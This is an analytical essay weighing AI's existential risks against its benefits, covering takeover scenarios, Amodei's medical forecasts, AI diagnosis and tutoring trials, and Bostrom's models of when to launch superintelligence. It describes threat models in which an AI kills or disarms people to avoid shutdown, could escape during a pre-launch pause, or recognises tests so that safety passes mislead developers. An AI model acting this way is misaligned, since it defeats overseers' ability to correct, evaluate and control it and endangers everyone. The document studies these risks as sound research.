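#### Why AI might kill people

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they still held that view a year later (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026). The AI might kill people without hating them, by taking the land, energy and materials they need, much as builders destroy an anthill without any feelings about ants.

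Waste heat from AI-run industry could by itself make Earth uninhabitable for people, even if the AI had no goals involving them. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, about one six-thousandth of the solar power that Earth absorbs. If an AI-run industry started at that level and doubled its energy use every year, in less than 13 years it would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, which people could not survive. The doubling rate is an assumption, but any fast growth that continued on Earth would eventually reach the same point.

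The AI might also kill people for its own safety. People could try to switch it off, start a nuclear war or build a rival superintelligence. This gives the AI a reason to take away their weapons and computers, but not necessarily to kill them. Killing them would make sense if it took less effort or were more reliable than guarding them. That is most likely early on, because an AI that had securely won would have little to fear from people.

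#### Why AI might spare them

The usual reply to the concern about resources is that people need very few. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that could build in space could leave the planet its sunlight and lose almost nothing. An AI that cared about people even slightly might do so. Such slight concern is more plausible in AI models than in a mind built from scratch, because models learn from human writing and developers train them to be considerate.

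Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that wealth does not make anyone generous. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and a billionaire will not hand a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. This shows that an AI would need some concern for people to spare them, even if that took few of its resources, but not that it would lack such concern. Yudkowsky also doubts that a slight concern would be for the right thing, since an AI might value something that resembles human happiness and find a way to produce it with fewer resources than keeping people alive would take.

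Sparing people would also require a bigger sacrifice from the AI at first than the sunlight figure suggests. Until it had factories in space, it would have to build on Earth, and keeping the air, water and climate fit for people would slow it down. An AI that cared only slightly about people might not accept a delay of several years, even if it would later give up a two-billionth of the Sun's light for them. Extinction is therefore a serious possibility after a takeover, but not a certainty, and much would depend on how strongly the AI cared about people and how much of a hurry it was in.

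#### A good outcome without human control

Some researchers think people could do well without being in charge. Hinton suggested in 2025 that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The baby gets what it needs because its mother cares about it, even though it does not understand her or give her orders in any ordinary sense.

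People under such an AI might be healthier, safer and freer in daily life than under any human government so far. But they could not stop it if its concern turned out to be misplaced. Humanity might also never be able to leave the AI's care, as a child can leave its parents' care after growing up.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued instead that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. If the successors led rich lives, human extinction might not end everything of value. But nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, and a future of machines that felt nothing would be empty however much they achieved. Even if the successors flourished, that would do little for the people who had died to make room for them.

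## The benefits that AI development could bring

People who think the risk of losing control is worth taking usually cite fewer deaths from disease and ageing, faster economic growth, scientific discovery, and protection against pandemics and war. AI already brings some of these benefits on a small scale. The largest benefits are still only forecast, and the best-known forecasts come from people who build AI.

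### What the optimists expect

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is still the fullest optimistic case for AI. It covers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei describes how good the outcome could be if everything goes right, and does not estimate how likely that is.

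The central prediction is that such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that biology lacks talent more than equipment, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast because many of them don't depend on one another. He doubts that AI could do a century's work in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

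| Area | Amodei's hope for the 5–10 years after powerful AI | Obstacles he concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Poverty may keep treatments from reaching everyone |
| Cancer | 95 per cent fewer deaths and new cases, or better | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Mental illness | Cures or prevention for most of it | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
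| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 | Researchers need a reliable early sign that a drug slows ageing |
| Poverty | Growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, as a "dream scenario" | Corruption, weak institutions, and automation in countries that have not yet industrialised |
| Peace and democracy | Possible, but only if people fight for them | AI also improves propaganda and surveillance |

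Some of these figures are not fully supported by the argument behind them. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100. A 95 per cent fall would take 148 years, so a compressed century of progress at the old rate would not achieve it. Reaching the growth target would take the full ten years. Growth of 20 per cent a year would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is roughly China's level today. Population growth would lower both figures.

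The lifespan forecast is the least well supported. Amodei calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that most of this rise came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Slowing ageing is a different task, and nobody could observe within ten years whether a drug lets people live to 150.

In September 2026 Amodei repeated the main claim, that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". Regulation makes that timetable tight. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process, so a cure would have to enter the process by about 2029 to reach patients by 2036. Drugs that work very well can go faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, winning approval in nine months. Amodei also wants regulators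 to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests.

### The evidence so far

AI has come closest to this promise in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, according to The Decoder. In November the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved using AI. These results support Amodei's view that AI can find what the best human researchers have missed for decades. They are weaker evidence of what AI can do in medicine, where results have to be tested on patients.

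The best medical evidence concerns diagnosis. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a test of Microsoft's system MAI-DxO, which the company announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system worked through simulated cases, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results came in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

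| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference works | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. The doctors worked alone, without the specialists they could have consulted in a hospital, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

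Researchers there and at Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on cases that included real emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). So AI can probably improve diagnosis, but neither study shows how many lives this would save, since a correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists and the patient can get it.

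Trials of AI tutors have measured their effects on students, with mixed results. The most encouraging is *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had planned. Their test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company set the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used the tutor.

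*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students gain from Khan Academy without AI. They rarely used the tutor, and the median student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they had made a mistake.

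Other trials fit this pattern. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports that nearly half of the young children in its trial never used the AI reading tutor they were supposed to use on their own, even though time was set aside for it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that, among more than 6,000 students in an experiment, those with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. The teachers in Sierra Leone had built the tutor into their lessons, which probably explains much of their success. A more capable model might have made little difference in Tennessee, where the students were not asking the AI for help.

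### Which benefits need more powerful AI

None of the systems in these trials is superintelligent, and hospitals and schools could keep learning to use them if frontier development stopped. Specialised systems could bring further benefits. AlphaFold, whose creators won a Nobel Prize for it, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot take actions such as sending an email or breaking into a server.

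Amodei expects the great acceleration in biology to come from AI that works as a "virtual biologist", not from tools like AlphaFold alone. Such an AI would invent methods, design experiments and run them through laboratory robots or human assistants. If he is right, the largest medical gains depend on capable agents that work for long periods with little supervision, which are also the systems that people might lose control of. But a biology agent could do its job without some dangerous permissions, such as access to the open internet or to the software that trains AI models.

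In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) hopes for more than Amodei's virtual biologists would probably need to achieve. He expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to "full youthful vigor". Weaker AI could perhaps do this eventually, but nobody knows how to do it now, and the case for needing superintelligence is strongest here. Present systems also provide the least evidence here, so anyone who gives rejuvenation a lot of weight is relying mainly on theory.

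### What a delay would cost

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year. That is an upper limit on how many deaths from ordinary causes a one-year delay in AI development could lead to. The real number would be much lower, since no treatment reaches everyone at once or prevents every death.

The case for building AI soon should count only the lives that would be lost by waiting, not every life that AI might ever save. Suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year, and a cure arrives in 2035 with fast AI development or in 2045 with slow development. By 2100 the early cure would have saved 39 million lives and the late one 33 million. Fast development therefore saves 6 million more lives, the number of people the disease kills in ten years. If ordinary research would have found the cure in 2040 anyway, fast development saves only 3 million more.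 It saves the full 39 million only if the alternative is that nobody ever finds the cure, for example because AI is permanently banned and the problem is too hard for people to solve without it.

The same reasoning applies to AI development as a whole. The benefits should include only what careful AI development would add over the best alternative, which is unlikely to be a world without AI. The alternative might be slower development, during which scientists make better use of the models they have, or a focus on specialised systems for medicine. The risk should also be compared with the risk under the alternative, because one company stopping does not remove the danger if its competitors continue.

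Delaying AI by a year would not necessarily delay cures by a year. If approval takes longer than discovery, a government that slowed frontier development and sped up drug trials might get some cures sooner than one that did neither. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, still wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time on alignment.

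Someone who dies five years before ageing can be stopped may lose centuries of life, compared with a few decades for someone who dies five years before an ordinary cure arrives. This is why even short delays in AI development can look very harmful in Bostrom's model of life expectancy.

### Who would receive the gains

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Smallpox is a partial precedent, since a worldwide campaign eradicated it in the 1970s. A malaria vaccine that people needed only once would also be much easier to distribute than a drug they need at every infection. But many existing treatments still do not reach everyone who needs them, and clinics would still need funding even if AI produced better treatments. Benefits were also uneven in the Sierra Leone trial, where the students who were already good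 at mathematics gained most. By the trial's estimates, a student who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

The gains from economic growth may be harder to share than those from medicine. Several East Asian countries caught up with rich ones through exports, and automation could make that route harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. Within rich countries, Amodei fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". If output doubled but workers' share of it fell from 60 to 25 per cent, workers would earn $50 for every $60 they earned before.

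A government could easily make up that loss out of so much growth, but whether it would is a political matter. Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or capital gains to pay for income support. If AI had replaced most workers, however, the people who needed the money could no longer strike for it. This is one way gradual disempowerment could leave most people with little benefit even if the total were large.

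### Protection against other dangers

AI could also reduce the background hazard, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than AI. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help countries avoid war and advise on the consequences of large decisions. He expects the danger from other new technologies to grow without such a system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

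AI may increase the danger of pandemics before it improves protection against them. An attacker who used AI to design a virus would need to succeed only once. Defenders would have to detect the virus, develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them, and AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Amodei himself thinks that biological risks may soon follow the cybersecurity risks that AI already poses. Faster drug approval would help defenders, and governments could start working on it without waiting for more powerful AI.

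AI could make war more or less likely. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will inherently favour peace or democracy. In 2024 he proposed that democracies use AI to gain a clear military lead while offering other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. This strategy might deter an attack, or convince a rival to attack before the lead became overwhelming.

Even if AI makes the world safer from other threats, the safety benefit of having it sooner is limited to the risk it removes during the extra years. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year and AI would halve it. Getting AI ten years earlier would then prevent about half a percentage point of risk (10 × 0.05). For this benefit alone, it would be worth accepting at most that much extra risk of an equally bad catastrophe caused by AI. If the chance from other causes were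 1 per cent a year, the limit would be about 5 percentage points.

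## Weighing risk against benefit for people alive today

One way to compare the dangers of AI with its benefits is to ask how each would change people's life expectancy. Bostrom does this in the paper that imagines superintelligence restoring old people to youth. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later and can give a very different answer.

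Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. He argues that people alive today are in a similar position because they will all die within some decades unless medicine changes radically.

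### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence now, meaning they put it to use on a large scale, or never do. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, and stays there. People then live for about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. When the chance of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy if

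(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

These limits apply only to the choice between launching now and never launching. Someone who would accept a 50 per cent risk if the alternative were no superintelligence might still prefer to wait ten years if that reduced the risk to 20 per cent.

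### How long to wait

A simplified model shows how to find the best time. Suppose people care only about surviving to a good outcome. The background hazard, here each person's yearly chance of dying from other causes, is *m*. The risk of a failed launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at rate *k* as safety work progresses, so after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*). The chance of living until the launch and then surviving it is

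S(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)).

For people still alive, waiting a little longer has a cost of *m*(1 − *p*), because some of those who would have survived the launch die before it. The gain is *kp*, the fall in the launch risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best time to launch is when

*kp* = *m*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

With 40 years left on average, people's annual death rate, *m*, is 0.025. If *k* is 0.1, the risk falls by nearly a tenth each year, and the best time to launch is when it reaches 0.025/0.125 = 20 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes ln(0.5/0.2)/0.1, or about 9 years, to fall that far. Launching at that point gives a person alive today a 64 per cent chance of reaching a good outcome, compared with 50 per cent for launching now and 57 per cent for launching in 20 years.

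The table uses the same background hazard and starting risk but varies the speed of safety progress.

| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 50% |
| 0.05 | 8.1 years | 33% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 years | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 years | 5% |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 1% |

In the model, the optimal wait before launch is short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting gains little. If it is slow, people die of other causes faster than the launch becomes safer. Launching immediately can therefore be the best choice even when the risk is very high, because people would not live long enough to benefit from a safer launch.

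Bostrom's own model also counts the years people live before the launch, but the pattern is the same. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is best to launch immediately if safety work cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, to wait 9.4 years if it cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, and to wait about one year if it cuts the risk by 99 per cent a year. Waiting several decades is best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

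Nobody has measured *k*. Researchers can measure how much a new training method reduces blackmail in a test, but not how much it reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. More money and talent for safety research could raise this rate, so a government that accepted the model would have a reason to try to change it as well as to choose a date.

### Giving years different weights

The 97 per cent limit depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that each year counts about 3 per cent less than the one before. By his formulas, an expected 40 years of life then count as about 18, and an expected 1,400 as about 33. The limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97 to about 44 per cent.

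He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more willing to launch. Finally, he assumes that each extra year is worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they do not value twice as many years twice as much. In his main version, based on estimates from health economics, ten times as much life is worth only about 5.5 times as much (10^0.74).

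The table gives the best wait in three cases, adding one assumption in each row.

| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all years count equally) | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
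| Extra years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes shift the date but not the basic result. That is fair for the middle column, where the wait stays between about 7 and 11 years. It is less convincing for the last column, where reasonable people who differ only in how they value future years could disagree by almost three decades about how long to wait.

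The quality of life after the launch has a limited effect on when it is best to launch. With the 3 per cent discount rate, a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait is still about 3.6 years even if life after the launch is infinitely good. People have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so a better life afterwards also gives them a reason to make the launch safer.

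### Building quickly, then pausing

Safety research may progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system they are worried about. They could examine its weights, test it in confined settings and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment.

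He assumes that once such a system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year. After that it falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and then by 2 per cent a year. The risk falls by almost half over the first 16 months. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent, falling by 5 per cent a year until the system exists. The best plan is then to pause for about 16 months after building it. If developers could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it now and pause for the same 16 months. They would launch five years earlier, but at a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

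This early burst of progress is plausible, but it is an assumption. The model also puts all the danger at launch, but a system could cause harm while developers are still studying it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test. A pause before deployment would be much less useful if the system could escape during it.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which let developers use a launch rule based on the results instead of a fixed date. The developers do not know the system's true risk of catastrophe, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut that risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that point, so a system with an 80 per cent risk fails 80 per cent of the time. Repeated passes favour launching sooner, and failures favour waiting. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average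 risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent.

These tests are good at identifying very risky systems but poor at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 5 per cent risk would be about 107 times as likely to pass three in a row as one with an 80 per cent risk. But a system with a 10 per cent risk would be only 1.4 times as likely to pass all three as one with a 20 per cent risk. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often. If a system recognises when it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, its passes could mislead developers who followed the rule.

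#### If the pause does not happen

Building the system quickly makes sense in the model largely because a pause follows. The table shows what happens in the five-year scenario if the pause fails. It uses Bostrom's rates of safety progress but, as in the simplified model, counts only the chance that a person alive now survives to a good outcome.

| | 16-month pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system now | 72% | 50% |
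| Build it in five years | 68% | 54% |

Building now gains about 3 percentage points if the pause happens and loses about 4 if it does not. On these figures, building now is worthwhile only if the pause is more than 55 per cent likely. This assumes that building now does not change that likelihood. If it intensified competition, a pause would become less likely and the case for building now would be weaker.

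Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing and that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. A company that paused alone for 16 months would therefore probably lose its lead. He also warns that a pause could come too early, push work into military programmes or become a permanent ban. Whether governments could organise a better pause is a political question outside the scope of the model.

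### Old and young

The best launch date depends on how many years a person has left, so using the average of 40 years hides a conflict between people. In the simplified model, with *k* at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, someone with 10 years left has a background hazard of 0.1 a year and should accept a launch at once. Someone with 60 years left should wait about 12.5 years, until the risk has fallen to 14 per cent.

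Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old and the sick should prefer earlier launch dates than the young and healthy. People who are poor or miserable should also prefer earlier dates, because they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch.

This changes if about 70 years is a full life and later years add little. Old people would then have little to gain from a launch, and young people could lose years they would otherwise probably have had. Bostrom rejects this view because people may be judging later years by the illness and loneliness that now often come with old age, and superintelligence might remove both. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining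 year for excellent health. Their answers are good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would value a thousand more years.

The people who decide when to launch advanced AI may not be typical. Bostrom notes that if they are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group could postpone the launch again. If the decision fell to ageing company founders who wanted to live long enough to benefit, they could launch sooner.

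### Consent

Nobody could opt out of the launch of an AI system that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

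Bostrom answered a similar criticism by separating the analysis from the decision. A doctor can work out the odds of an operation without deciding whether the patient should have it, and people can work out the consequences of different launch dates without deciding who should choose one. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the objection to acting on it. A developer who launched to raise the average person's life expectancy would still be risking the lives of people who had refused.

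Stopping AI development would also affect people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if a cure had come sooner. But many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an existing one. On that view, launching an AI system requires more consent than stopping development does, and a launch is justified only if its danger is much smaller than its benefit.

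Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were already seriously ill. But if he is right about most people, the model overstates how much risk they would accept, even after it allows for extra years being worth less and less.

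He also worries that policymakers will treat the paper as advice, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one view implies. In discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that it is the one he would endorse overall. He also accepted that people might quote the paper loosely to support acceleration. The paper states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

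### A risk to everyone or certain death for most

A commenter on the paper pointed out that the go/no-go calculation gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 per cent of people. A person chosen at random has the same chance of survival in both cases. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the second would kill nearly 8 billion people so that about 250 million could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this horrifying, but the first may be worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild.

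Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable, and that his later models add other considerations. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. Certain death for most people would also create great inequality, since a few would live for centuries and the rest would die.

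The reply refutes the claim that Bostrom recommends accepting a 97 per cent risk. But the commenter's point still applies to the timing models, because Bostrom also judges outcomes in them by the average person's prospects. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is when the risk is still about 32 per cent. Someone who would never allow a technology that was certain to kill a third of humanity needs a further reason to accept this risk. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress might be that reason, but it is weak if the developers know the danger and could wait.

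The calculation also leaves out failures that people survive. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. But life under its control might be worse than death. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest risk that would justify launching would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent. People who value freedom for its own sake would also count a comfortable life under permanent AI control as a loss that a model of life expectancy does not measure.

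### Children and the survival of humanity

People alive today care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have time to wait, while the grandchildren might accept an earlier one to save their grandparents.

This answer covers only concern for particular people who are already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after they and everyone they know have died. Bostrom acknowledges these wishes but leaves them to a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction. But people alive now hold these wishes, so a person-affecting view could count them without giving any weight to the interests of future generations.

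Even a modest wish to help future generations can greatly change how long it makes sense to wait. The commenter who compared the 97 per cent risk with certain death for most people also supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the simplified model, a similar sacrifice would lower a person's chance of reaching a good outcome from 64 to 57 per cent. In return, people could wait about 19 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 20 to about 7 per cent. Around the date that best serves self-interest, waiting longer only slightly lowers each person's chance of a good outcome but makes everyone's extinction much less likely. A purely self-interested calculation is therefore a poor guide for people who care even a little about future generations.

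### How much life superintelligence would add

The figure of 1,400 years is an illustration, not a forecast, and no experiment has shown that people could live that long. Bostrom considers it conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent fatal accidents and many other deaths unrelated to ageing. But the model assumes that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. New treatments would need time to reach people, and many of those with the most to gain from an early launch could die before the treatments arrived.

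Ordinary medicine, or AI tools that fall well short of superintelligence, could also lengthen life. Bostrom shows that this would make longer waits more attractive, but he does not estimate how likely such progress is. In the simplified model, if people had 80 years left on average instead of 40, the best wait would rise from about 9 to 15 years and the risk at launch would fall from 20 to 11 per cent. Anyone who thinks such progress is likely should therefore favour a longer wait than the main results suggest.

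Doubt about life extension lowers the go/no-go limit more if people also discount the future. Suppose a successful launch has a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise gives them 60. Average life expectancy after success is 194 years, and the limit is still 79 per cent, because the small chance of a very long life accounts for most of that average. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the limit falls to about 19 per cent.

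## Weighing risk against benefit when future generations count

On the impersonal view, human extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Counting those lives can make it best to wait much longer before launching superintelligence. Bostrom left this analysis out of his 2026 work on timing and wrote that it "might never get done", but he had published its central argument in 2003.

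### Why a long delay can cost little

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. For the second figure, Bostrom assumes that one star's energy could power 10⁴² calculations a second and that a mind needs 10¹⁷.

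Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed because galaxies last for billions of years, even though these numbers seem to support hurrying. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a 1 per cent chance of never reaching them would shorten that time by an average of 10 million years, while a ten-year delay would shorten it by only ten. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

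The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living and that their value adds up, however many there are and however late they come. Bostrom thinks weaker versions of these assumptions would be enough. But the argument also depends on humanity having a very long future. If humanity faced a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year for ever, it would last 1,000 years on average, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of only 10 years. The argument's figure of 10 million years makes sense only if people can eventually make themselves almost completely safe, perhaps with the help of AI.

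### A different hazard in the timing formula

The formula for the best launch date, *p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*), also works on the impersonal view if *m* is changed from the yearly chance that a person alive today dies to the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from causes other than AI. The change is needed because ordinary deaths do not end the human future.

Suppose this hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and, as before, the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls at a rate *k* of 0.1. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. That takes ln(0.5/0.0099)/0.1, or about 39 years. With ordinary mortality in the formula, the best wait was about 9 years and the acceptable risk was 20 per cent.

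| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity reaches a good outcome | Chance that a person alive today does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 9 years | 20% | 79% | 64% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 95% | 37% |

The longer wait is much better for humanity but much worse for people alive today. At the current rate, about 1.9 billion people would die of ordinary causes during the extra 30 years, though AI would not have saved them all. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on a view that demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation to reduce existential risk. They also think governments don't need that view, since standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

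The two views disagree most when safety work is slow. If *k* is 0.01, launching immediately is best for people alive today, but waiting about 170 years is best on the impersonal view.

The acceptable launch risk also depends on the assumed extinction hazard. An earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, involves the same trade-off between the background danger and the danger of the launch. In models of this kind, accepting a risk of a few per cent can still be rational for humanity. At a hazard of 0.3 per cent a year, the acceptable launch risk is about 3 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it is 9 per cent and the best wait falls to 17 years. A government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war might therefore launch at a risk of 9 per cent, even if humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 per cent.

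All these figures are based on the assumption that a failed launch would mean the loss of everything. But if AI replaced people and built a flourishing civilisation, a strictly impartial person would give that some value. If such a future were half as good as one with people in it, the acceptable risk would double to 2 per cent, and the best wait would fall from 39 to 32 years. If it were 90 per cent as good, the wait would fall to 16 years. Nobody knows how good such a future would be, or whether AI systems would have experiences at all, but there is still a case for a long wait unless their future would be nearly as good as ours.

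### Trading economic growth against extinction

Economists usually count future people but give less weight to welfare that comes later. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can use AI to raise everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year, at a 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction. The planner decides how many years to use AI before stopping for good.

The choice depends on what a year of life is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which Jones converts to about $250,000 a year, or six times average consumption of about $40,000. Using AI for another year carries a 1 per cent risk of losing something worth six times consumption. That expected loss, 6 per cent of consumption, is smaller than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner goes ahead at first. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more. The planner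 stops when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

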